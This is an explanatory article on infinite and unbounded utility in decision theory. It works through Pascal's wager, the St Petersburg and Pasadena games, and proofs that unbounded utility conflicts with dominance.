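# Infinite and unbounded utility in decision theory

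## What utility numbers are and how they are assigned

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when results are uncertain. It gives every possible result a number, called its utility, and ranks choices by their average utility, weighted by probability. The theory works well for decisions about umbrellas, insurance and most investments. It runs into difficulty when some result seems to have infinite utility, or when utilities have no upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of rival theories, lists infinite and unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility.

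In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that eternal life with God has infinite value, so any chance of it is worth wagering for. In 1713, Nicolas Bernoulli described a coin game in which every prize is finite but the average prize is infinite. The two puzzles have different sources, and telling them apart requires being clear about what a utility number is.

### Outcomes, gambles and expected utility

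An outcome is one complete way things may turn out after a choice. Strictly, it includes everything about the resulting world that matters to the person choosing, though writers usually mention only the part the choice affects. A gamble is a set of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. For example, a ticket might have a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. Getting $100 for certain is a gamble with one outcome. Many authors call a gamble a "lottery" or "prospect".

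The prizes of a gamble may themselves be gambles. Suppose a gamble gives the ticket above if a fair coin lands heads and $100 if it lands tails. This is a half-and-half mixture of the two prizes. Multiplying the probabilities through gives a one-stage gamble with a 75% chance of $100, a 10% chance of $200 and a 15% chance of $300. The theory treats the two-stage and one-stage versions as the same gamble.

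A utility function u gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is then

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, considers a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Say that staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry with an umbrella has 5, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

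If the three numbers are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which reverses the advice. The theory therefore needs more than a ranking of outcomes. The numbers must also show how large the gaps between outcomes are, which requires a way to measure those gaps.

### Measuring a utility

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using chances to measure how much more a person prefers one option to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The method sets the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The traveller then compares Bangkok for certain with a gamble that leads to Cardiff with some chance and to Amsterdam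 otherwise, and the chance is varied until she finds the two equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If she were willing to swap Bangkok for a small chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would be only slightly above Amsterdam's.

These three numbers can be used to work out how she should rank gambles she has never considered. For example, one gamble might offer a 50% chance of Bangkok and another a 40% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise in both. The Bangkok gamble has expected utility 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375 and the Cardiff gamble has 0.4, so she should choose the Cardiff gamble.

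Outcomes better than Cardiff fit on the same scale. Suppose the traveller would like a year of travel round the world even more. Let p be the chance of that year, with Amsterdam otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as Cardiff for certain. Since p × u(year) must equal 1, the year has utility 1/p. If p is one in twenty, the year has utility 20. Saying that an outcome has utility one million on this scale therefore means that she would give up a sure trip to Cardiff for any chance of that outcome greater than one in a million, with Amsterdam otherwise. Much of the later argument is about whether any outcome should be assigned a utility that large.

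The choice of 0 and 1 as end points was arbitrary. If Amsterdam scores 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must score 4, which is three quarters of the way up. Every number on the new scale is four times the old one plus one, and the two gambles above now score 2.5 and 2.6, in the same order as before. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, but measure the same temperatures. A change of scale preserves the ratios between gaps. The walker's two sets of numbers led to different choices because these ratios differ. Carrying the umbrella lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best in one set and a third of the way up in the other, so the two sets describe walkers with different preferences.

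A utility therefore has no meaning in isolation, and "twice the utility" means nothing until someone fixes a zero. One person's utilities also cannot be compared with another's. Two travellers who both rank Cardiff highest may both assign Bangkok a utility of 3/4, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

The procedure takes for granted that the traveller judges gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, writing in the 1940s, showed that this follows from four conditions on her preferences, none of which mentions utility:

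- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one to the other or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, keeps their order.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

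They proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes.

Continuity implies that every outcome is exactly as good as some mixture of the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome in that mixture is the outcome's utility. Independence implies that replacing each prize in a gamble with its matching mixture makes the gamble neither better nor worse. Combining the probabilities then leaves a gamble between only the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best outcome is the original gamble's expected utility. For instance, the traveller's 50% chance of Bangkok becomes a 37.5% chance of Cardiff. Since a higher chance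 of the best outcome is always better, gambles must be ranked by expected utility.

The theorem's support for the theory depends on how good the axioms are, and each axiom has critics. Completeness looks doubtful for unlike goods, because it is hard to say whether two more people learning to read is better or worse than two more people living to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, so she ends up with what she started with but less money.

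The French economist Maurice Allais gave a well-known counterexample to the independence axiom. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of $0 is set at 0, the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse. Some take this as evidence against the axiom, others as evidence that people choose badly.

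Continuity is the axiom most open to doubt when the stakes are very high. It implies that some risk of death is small enough to be worth taking for $10, which many people deny. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death. This reply is fair for ordinary goods and dangers, but it is much less obvious that it applies to heaven and hell.

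### Utility is neither money nor welfare

The measuring procedure does not involve money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic reason for distinguishing utility from money. A ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats is worth 10,000 ducats on average, and a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 for it. A pauper would be foolish to do so, because each extra ducat adds less utility than the one before, and the first few thousand change his life far more than the next few thousand.

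Utility in the present sense is also different from an amount of welfare, though the word has a history of meaning just that. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used "utility" for pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now use it for a measure of preference, and the preferences can be as unselfish as one likes. (Philosophers still dispute whether the numbers also measure something that exists apart from choices between gambles.)

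Knowing that one outcome contains a trillion times as much welfare as another does not settle how far apart their utilities are. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) considers someone who cares only about saving lives, always prefers saving more, and values every life equally. The axioms imply only that she maximises the expectation of some function that increases with the number of lives saved. This function need not be proportional to that number, and it can level off as quickly as she likes. Suppose her utility for saving n lives is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. Saving ten lives then has a utility of about 0.999, and saving a thousand has a utility of almost exactly 1. She will therefore prefer a 51% chance of saving ten people to a 50% chance of saving a thousand, without violating any axiom. Tarsney thinks a complete theory of choice should rule out this preference, while other theorists would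 leave that to ethics.

### Dominance

We can compare some gambles using only a ranking of outcomes, without utilities. The principles that allow this are called dominance principles, and they share the idea that a gamble that is better in every branch is better overall. In the simplest version, statewise dominance, one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good an outcome in every state of the world and a better outcome in at least one.

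Stochastic dominance compares chances instead. One gamble stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching each level of value is at least as high as the other's, and higher for some level. Tarsney explains the difference with two tickets on a fair coin toss. The table shows both tickets and an improved version of the Heads ticket.

| Ticket | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
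|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $1 | $0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tails | $0 | $2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Improved Heads | $2 | $0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, because both give the same chance of winning at least $1 and only the Tails ticket gives any chance of winning $2. It does not dominate the Heads ticket statewise, because the Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads.

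The third row shows why someone who accepts the statewise version might also accept the stochastic one. Improved Heads beats Heads statewise, since it pays more on heads and the same on tails. It also offers the same prizes as Tails, with the same chances. If only the prizes and their chances matter, Tails is as good as Improved Heads and so better than Heads. Someone who cares which way the coin lands for its own sake could resist this, but then the table does not describe her outcomes properly, because the dollar amounts leave out part of what she values.

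Stochastic dominance is one of the least controversial principles in the field. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of how people ought to choose that violates it, even among those that give up independence to accommodate Allais. But the principle often cannot rank two options. For example, it cannot rank a 50% chance of saving three lives against saving one life for certain, because the gamble has a higher chance of saving three but a lower chance of saving at least one. When all the expected utilities are finite, a gamble that stochastically dominates another also has the higher expected utility, so the two ways of ranking never conflict.

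### Bounded, unbounded and infinite utility

Utility is bounded if it always stays between some fixed finite upper and lower limits. It is unbounded if every outcome has a finite utility but the utilities lack an upper limit, a lower limit, or both. An outcome has infinite utility if its utility is greater than every finite number, or less than every finite number. Utilities can be unbounded without any of them being infinite, just as every whole number is finite even though there is no largest one.

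On the traveller's scale, with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the distinction shows up in her choices. If her utilities never exceed 1,000, she will always prefer a sure trip to Cardiff to a gamble that offers less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize and Amsterdam otherwise, whatever the prize. If her utilities have no upper limit, then for every chance above zero, however small, there is some prize big enough to make her take the gamble. But for any particular prize of finite utility, there is still a chance so low that she would choose Cardiff. If an outcome has infinite utility, she would give up Cardiff for any chance of it above zero.

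Such an outcome breaks the continuity axiom. Any mixture with some chance of the infinite prize is better than Cardiff, and a mixture with no chance of it is just Amsterdam, which is worse, so no mixture is exactly as good as Cardiff. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem therefore does not apply, and no ordinary number can represent the prize. Unbounded utility, by contrast, is compatible with all four axioms as long as each gamble has finitely many outcomes.

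Utility can be unbounded even when returns diminish, though diminishing returns are often thought to make it bounded. If the utility of money grows with its logarithm, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, but total utility eventually exceeds any limit. Utility can also be bounded even if lives, years or dollars could increase for ever, though people often assume otherwise. A rescuer whose utility from saving n people is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ always prefers to save more people, but her utility never reaches 1. Rescaling utility, by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant, cannot change whether it is bounded.

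Pascal's wager involves a single outcome of infinite utility. Bernoulli's coin game, with prizes in units of utility instead of money, involves only unbounded utility. Every prize is finite, but the list of prizes is endless, and the sum of all the prizes, each multiplied by its probability, is infinite.

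## Checking whether an expected utility calculation has an answer

Expected utility is always a finite number when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, each with finite utility. An infinite utility or infinitely many outcomes can make it infinite or undefined. Maximizing expected utility then no longer separates good choices from bad ones.

### An infinite outcome

Pascal argued that someone unsure whether God exists should lead a religious life, because the possible reward is infinite. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, states the argument in three premises. First, reason requires everyone to give God's existence some probability p above zero. Second, the utilities are those in the table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers. Third, reason requires everyone to choose the act with the highest expected utility, if there is one. "Wagering for God" means taking up a lasting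 way of life that fosters belief, so anyone who does not take it up has wagered against God.

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | finite |

The expected utility of the top row is p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁. Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves it unchanged. Wagering for God therefore has the higher expected utility whether p is a half or one in a trillion.

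Most critics have attacked the premises. Some atheists give God's existence a probability of zero, and Diderot pointed out that there may be more than one god to consider. Hájek, who develops earlier points by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, grants every premise and argues that the conclusion still does not follow. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is infinity, the same as for wagering outright. Decision theorists call a plan that leaves the choice of act to chance a mixed strategy.

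Replacing the coin with a die, or with a lottery in which only one of a million tickets leads to wagering, still gives infinite expected utility. Hájek then extends the point to ordinary acts. A person who goes out for a beer has some chance of ending up religious anyway, and so does a person who takes up devil worship. If those chances are above zero, both acts also have infinite expected utility. Every act then ties for best, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over another.

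One natural repair, which Schlesinger proposed in 1994, is to break the tie by choosing the act that gives the best chance of salvation. Hájek finds this principle plausible, but Pascal's argument does not contain it, so the argument as it stands is invalid. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson report a simpler argument for the same repair, that anyone offered either a 90% or a 10% chance of an infinite good should obviously take the 90% chance. The symbol ∞ cannot represent this difference, though some number systems with many sizes of infinity can. Those systems do not fit well with Pascal's theology. He held that adding one to infinity adds nothing, which agrees with his belief that nothing could be better than salvation. But if half of infinity is less than infinity, it is hard to see why infinity plus one should not be more than infinity.

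The ∞ symbol also hides finite differences. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) compares three coin tosses that all give infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first gives nothing, the second gives 10,000 units and the third takes away 10,000 units. The tosses differ only on tails, so the second is plainly the best and the third the worst. But all three have infinite expected utility, so ranking them by expected utility treats them as equal. This violates the independence axiom, because 10,000 units is better than nothing and mixing each with the same infinite prize should preserve that order.

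An expected utility calculation has no answer if an act has some chance of an infinitely good outcome and some chance of an infinitely bad one. Consider one gamble with a 90% chance of infinite utility and a 10% chance of infinitely negative utility, and another with the chances reversed. Anyone would prefer the first, but both expected utilities come to infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Suppose it equalled some number c. Since ∞ + 1 = ∞, subtracting ∞ from both sides gives c + 1 = c, which no number satisfies. If hell were infinitely bad, every act with some chance of leading to heaven and some chance of leading to hell would have no expected utility. Hájek and Jackson doubt that Pascal thought of hell in this way, because he wrote that God's justice to the damned is less vast than his mercy to the saved.

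We can recognise an outcome with infinite utility without any calculation, because a person's choices about it violate continuity. Hájek and Jackson imagine a dial that sets the chance of salvation, with $0 as the only alternative. The person prefers this gamble to a sure $1 at every setting above zero. If salvation had a very large finite utility instead, she would find the gamble and the dollar equally good at some setting, perhaps one in a trillion.

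The failure of continuity creates a tension in Pascal's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* points out, because the usual justification for maximising expected utility relies on that axiom. Hájek has argued that reason does not require continuity. Even if he is right, a defender of the Wager who gives up continuity needs another justification for maximising expected utility, the rule that the third premise relies on.

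Pascal may not need an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson observe that his argument only has to persuade actual people, and there are finitely many of them. Some positive probability for God's existence must therefore be the smallest that any of them holds, and a large enough finite reward will outweigh it. Suppose the smallest probability is one in a billion, a religious life costs 100 units, and salvation is worth a trillion units. Wagering then gains about 1,000 − 100 = 900 units on average, and tossing a coin over it gains only 450. Continuity holds and the mixed strategies no longer tie. The argument now depends on whether salvation really is worth a trillion units to the person deciding, which she may deny. (A huge finite reward at a tiny probability is also the pattern of Pascal's mugging.)

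### A sum that grows without limit

Nicolas Bernoulli's coin game produces an infinite expected utility without any infinite prize. A fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss k, the player receives 2ᵏ units. She has a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4 units, a 1/8 chance of 8 units, and so on. Each prize is twice the one before and half as likely, so every possible result adds exactly one unit to the average:

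(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The running total eventually exceeds any finite number, so mathematicians call the sum divergent. The game is named after the journal of the St Petersburg academy, where Nicolas Bernoulli's cousin Daniel published his solution in 1738, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

If the units are dollars and utility is proportional to money, a player should pay any price for a ticket. Yet three quarters of players win $4 or less, and only one in 512 wins more than $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25. Paul Samuelson's essay *Risk and Uncertainty* notes that a player who could repeat the game often enough would almost certainly come out ahead at any price. But average winnings grow by only about one dollar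 each time the number of games doubles, so recovering $25 a ticket takes about 33 million games.

The infinite value comes entirely from very large and very unlikely prizes. If the prize is capped at 2³⁰ units, about a billion, the first 30 outcomes still add one unit each to the expected value. Longer runs of tails have a combined probability of 1/2³⁰ and each pay 2³⁰, which adds one more unit, so the capped game is worth 31 units. Raising the cap about a thousandfold, to 2⁴⁰, makes it worth 41.

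The capped versions also show that the case for an infinite value does not rest only on the divergent sum. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers the capped versions, though not the full game, which has infinitely many outcomes. If the prizes are in units of utility, the game capped at 2³⁰ is exactly as good as 31 units for certain. The full game never gives a smaller prize than the capped one, so by dominance it is worth at least 31 units. The same reasoning with higher caps shows that it is worth more than any finite amount.

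#### Bernoulli's logarithm

Daniel Bernoulli's paper, published in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), treats the prizes as money and replaces each amount with its usefulness to the player. Gabriel Cramer had proposed part of this idea in 1728. Bernoulli took usefulness to be the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of usefulness.

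For a player with no other wealth, a prize of 2ᵏ has utility k × ln 2. The expected utility is then

ln 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …).

The sum in brackets is the average number of tosses needed to get heads, which is 2. The game therefore has an expected utility of 2 × ln 2, or ln 4, which is the utility of 4 units for certain. The most a player should pay rises slowly with wealth. The encyclopedia article *St. Petersburg paradox* calculates that someone with $1,000 should pay up to $10.95, and a millionaire up to $20.88. These prices are much closer to what people would actually pay.

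#### Menger's faster-growing prizes

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger argued that Bernoulli's solution fails if the prizes grow fast enough. When the prizes double, their logarithms rise by equal steps, and the shrinking probabilities keep the expected utility finite. Menger instead considered a game in which a player with wealth W who first gets heads on toss k receives W × exp(2ᵏ) − W, where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Her total wealth becomes W × exp(2ᵏ), whose logarithm is ln W + 2ᵏ, so she gains 2ᵏ in utility. Multiplying each gain by its probability, 1/2ᵏ, again gives the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ….

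If a utility function has no upper limit, then for each k = 1, 2, 3, ... there is an outcome with a utility of at least 2ᵏ. A game that gives the kth outcome with probability 1/2ᵏ has infinite expected utility, because each outcome adds at least 1 to the total. If no utility exceeds some limit M, no gamble can have an expected utility above M. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded. Many economists accepted this, and Samuelson called Menger's paper a classic beyond criticism. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) describes the most favoured explanation of the paradox as still being a limit on either utility or the number of tosses.

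Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, disputes Menger's mathematics. Menger wrote that no normal person would risk a whole fortune on his game, but Peters points out that even the smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth, so she could stake everything she owns and be certain to profit. Peters also notes that Bernoulli counted the ticket price as a separate loss of utility, and that losing everything is an infinite loss on a logarithmic scale. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) shows that Bernoulli's formula therefore gives an infinite net gain at any price below the player's wealth and no defined value at or above it. If "undefined" means "do not buy", the player's wealth is the upper limit on the price.

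Peters is right about Menger's example, but Menger's point holds for a slightly milder game that Peters himself describes, which pays exp(2ᵏ) dollars. The first three prizes are about $7, $55 and $2,981, and the fourth is about $8.9 million. Under Bernoulli's formula, a millionaire should be willing to pay $999,999 for a ticket, though seven times out of eight she would end up with less than $3,000. The formula stops her only from paying her entire fortune, so it still places an unreasonable value on the game.

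Peters proposes measuring how fast one player's wealth grows over a long series of gambles, instead of averaging over possible results. When the player reinvests winnings, this growth rate equals the expected change in the logarithm of wealth, which is a reason to use logarithms for investments. But the proposal concerns money that compounds, and it does not show how to evaluate a single gamble with prizes in units of utility.

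### A sum that depends on the order of its terms

Some gambles have no expected utility even though every prize is finite and the terms seem to add up to a sensible number. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the best-known example, the Pasadena game, in *Vexing expectations* (2004). A coin is again tossed until it lands heads. If heads first comes on toss k, the player wins 2ᵏ/k units when k is odd and loses that amount when k is even.

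| First heads on toss | Probability | Result | Probability × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +32/5 | +1/5 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −32/3 | −1/6 |

Adding the last column in this order gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which approaches ln 2, or about 0.69, so the game looks slightly favourable.

Now add the same terms in a different order, taking one gain and then two losses each time:

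1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term of the original list still appears exactly once. Combining each gain with the loss that follows it gives (1 − 1/2) = 1/2, then (1/3 − 1/6) = 1/6, then (1/5 − 1/10) = 1/10. The series becomes

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Each term is half the matching term of the original series, so the game's calculated value is now half of ln 2, or about 0.35, although the game has not changed.

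Adding the same terms in a different order can give any total. The gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach a total of 2, we add gains until the running total passes 2, which takes eight of them. We then subtract the first loss, 1/2, which brings the total down to about 1.52. We add more gains until it passes 2 again, subtract the next loss, and keep alternating. Every term is eventually used, and because the terms shrink towards zero, the running total settles at 2. The same method works for a million or minus a million. The total can also go to plus or minus infinity if we take enough gains between losses, or enough losses between gains.

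Nover and Hájek deny that the order of the tosses is the correct one, and there is good reason to, because the definition of a gamble doesn't put the outcomes in any order. A single spin of a wheel could offer the same gamble, with half of the rim for the first result, a quarter for the second, and so on. The sectors could be in any order around the wheel, and there would be no tosses to order them by.

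*Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) defends the opposite view, that decision theory is right to be sensitive to the order in which terms are added. On this view, the theory gives several conflicting verdicts on the Pasadena game rather than none. Even so, specifying an order does not give every game an expected utility. If every second prize in the St Petersburg game becomes a loss of the same size, the terms are 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

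The usual axioms do not determine values for the Pasadena and St Petersburg games either. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) reports a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite values for the two games are consistent with those axioms. The same holds for the Altadena game, which is the Pasadena game with every result raised by one unit (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A person could therefore satisfy the axioms and still value the Pasadena game above the Altadena game, even though the Altadena game pays more however the coin lands.

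### Adding the gains and losses separately

We can detect all of these failures by adding up the gains and the losses separately. We multiply each positive utility by its probability and add the results, then do the same for the negative utilities, ignoring their minus signs. All the terms in each sum have the same sign, so their order cannot affect the total.

| Total of gains | Total of losses | Expected utility | Example |
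|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | An ordinary number | Taking an umbrella |
| Infinite | Finite | Plus infinity | Pascal's Wager; St Petersburg game |
| Finite | Infinite | Minus infinity | St Petersburg game with losses for prizes |
| Infinite | Infinite | No value | Chances of both heaven and an infinitely bad hell; Pasadena game |

The result does not depend on where we place the zero of the utility scale. Moving the zero changes each total by at most the size of the move, so it cannot make a finite total infinite or an infinite total finite.

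Checking that the terms get smaller is not enough. In the Pasadena game, the terms shrink towards zero, but so slowly that the gains still add up to infinity. If utilities are bounded, the total gains and total losses are always finite, so no check is needed.

### How the failure spreads to other choices

A gamble with infinite expected utility can ruin the calculation even for choices that have only a tiny chance of leading to it. Suppose a person can spend the evening at a concert, worth 10 units to her, or at a dull meeting, worth 2. She thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone at the meeting will offer her a free St Petersburg game with prizes in units of utility. The expected utility of the meeting is then almost 2 units plus a billionth of infinity, which is infinity, so maximising expected utility means going to the meeting. If she thinks the same offer might also be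 made at the concert, both evenings have infinite expected utility, and the calculation gives her no reason to prefer either.

If the meeting carries even a one-in-a-billion chance of a Pasadena game, its expected utility is undefined, and she cannot compare it with the concert's 10 units. Multiplying the game's terms by one in a billion makes each term smaller, but the total gains and total losses are both still infinite. An option that also carried some chance of a St Petersburg game would have an undefined expected utility too, since adding more gains does not make the total losses finite.

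If two options carry the same chance of the same game, it seems that someone choosing between them should ignore the game and compare the rest. The independence axiom supports this, because the game is common to both options. But subtracting one expected utility from the other does not remove the game. With the St Petersburg game, the subtraction is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. With the Pasadena game, neither option has an expected utility to subtract. Rules that compare options one state of the world at a time can avoid the problem.

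She may face one of these games even if she doesn't expect anyone to offer her one, because her uncertainty about an act's consequences may have the same structure. If she gives a probability of 1/2ᵏ to consequences worth 2ᵏ units, for every positive integer k, the act is a St Petersburg game.

Any positive probability of such a game, however small, leaves an act without a finite expected utility. A probability of exactly zero would avoid this, since decision theorists take zero times infinity to be zero. But Hájek notes that many philosophers reserve zero for contradictions, arguing that a person who gives zero to something possible could never be moved by evidence for it. Someone who agrees with them and has unbounded utilities will find it hard to name any act with a finite expected utility, because almost anything she does could lead to such a game.

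### The reply that no bank could pay

Many people first respond to the St Petersburg game by saying that nobody could honour the promise. A bank with 2³⁰ dollars, about a billion, cannot pay a prize of 2³¹ dollars. It is really offering the capped game, which is worth $31 to someone whose utility is proportional to money. A bank with a thousand times as much could offer a game worth $41. Chen and Wang (2024) observe in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that most people agree the total amount of money in the world is finite. So no real ticket for dollar prizes has an infinite average value, and the low prices people would pay are not especially puzzling.

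A cap does not always give such a stable answer, even for money. Chen and Wang review disaster losses, which statisticians often describe with a "tail index". If the index is α, the chance of a loss larger than x falls roughly in proportion to 1/xᵅ. When α is 1 or less, the average loss in the model is infinite. The St Petersburg game has an index of 1. In the studies they collect, the estimated index is about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and losses from cyber risks.

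Actual losses are finite too, so an insurer can cap the losses in the model, but the average then depends largely on the cap. With an index of 0.7, raising a large cap a thousandfold makes the average about eight times as large. The same change adds only ten units to the value of the St Petersburg game. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or misleading results. In these cases the infinite average is useful because it shows that no reliable average exists.

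The reply that no bank could pay the largest prizes is much weaker when the prizes are in units of utility. Unbounded utility means that for any outcome, however good, the person would value some other outcome at least twice as much. That outcome might involve more lives saved or more years of happiness, so a shortage of money does not rule it out. Someone could reply instead that value itself has an upper limit, but this amounts to accepting bounded utility.

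A defender of the reply might extend it from money to everything else. Perhaps the universe can supply only so many lives or happy years, so that every promise above some level is false. This would settle the matter for someone who knew the limit. But a person who is unsure of it has to average over the possibilities, and the average can be infinite even if she is certain that some limit exists. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/n to the universe being able to supply a prize of 2ⁿ units, for every n. If the largest possible prize is 2ⁿ, the game is worth n + 1 units. Averaging these values with her probabilities gives

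1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which is infinite. If her confidence instead halved with each step, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4, the sum in brackets would be 2 and the game would be worth just 3 units. The "no bank could pay" reply therefore works only if her confidence in larger and larger prizes falls fast enough, and expected utility theory by itself does not require that it should.

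## Proofs that unbounded utility conflicts with basic rules of choice

Several proofs show that a person who ranks all gambles, and whose prizes keep getting better fast enough, must break some very simple rule of choice. These proofs concern preferences between gambles and don't require calculating the value of an infinite gamble. They therefore count against the idea that an infinite or undefined expected utility is only a fault in the arithmetic, and that someone with unbounded utilities has sensible preferences and just needs a better formula to summarise them.

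### A gamble that is better than itself

In 2022 the computer scientist Paul Christiano published a short proof of this kind. It starts with an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, meaning that a person would rather have an even chance of the next prize or nothing than be sure of the current one. If the prizes are extra years of happy life, and she always prefers an even chance of three times as many years over a sure gain, the list can be nothing, 1 year, 3 years, 9 years, 27 years and so on.

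One gamble gives nothing with probability 1/2, 1 year with probability 1/4, 3 years with probability 1/8, and so on. We replace each prize with a 1/2 chance of the next prize and a 1/2 chance of nothing.

| Original prize | Chance | Exchanged for an even chance of |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | nothing or 1 year |
| 1 year | 1/4 | nothing or 3 years |
| 3 years | 1/8 | nothing or 9 years |
| 9 years | 1/16 | nothing or 27 years |

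She prefers every one of these exchanges, so the new gamble is better than the old one in every branch. But a prize of 1 year can come only from the first row, with a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A prize of 3 years can come only from the second row, with a chance of 1/8, and the pattern continues in later rows. Half of every row goes to nothing, so the total chance of nothing is 1/2. The old gamble has these same prizes and chances, so the two gambles are identical, and the old gamble is better than itself.

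In symbols, let X₀ be the worst prize, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on the later ones, and G the gamble. Then

G = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …

G = ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₃) + …

The first bracket is better than X₀, the second is better than X₁, the third is better than X₂, and so on.

Apart from the list of prizes, the proof uses two principles. One is that A and B can't each be better than the other, which implies that nothing is better than itself. The other is dominance for infinitely many branches: if each branch of one gamble is better than the matching branch of another, the first gamble is better. The branches may themselves be gambles. The proof also treats two gambles with the same prizes and chances as the same gamble, however many stages they have. It does not need completeness, transitivity, continuity or a utility function.

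The proof adds up only probabilities, which are never negative and total one, so grouping them differently cannot change their sum. This avoids the problem in the Pasadena game, where rearranging an infinite sum can change its total.

The problem does not arise if the list has a last prize. Suppose the list stopped at 27 years, with 9 years and 27 years each having a chance of 1/16. She keeps the 27 years because there is nothing to exchange them for. After the other exchanges, the chance of nothing has fallen from 16/32 to 15/32 and the chance of 27 years has risen from 2/32 to 3/32, so the gamble has improved. Each prize we add to the end of the list halves the chance that moves from nothing to the top prize. In the endless list, the exchanges leave every chance unchanged, though she still prefers to make each exchange.

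The prizes need not double at each step. If each prize is 1% better than the last, then, given transitivity and independence, each is more than twice as good as the one seventy places before it. This makes the proof similar to an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas about people who always accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a much larger prize.

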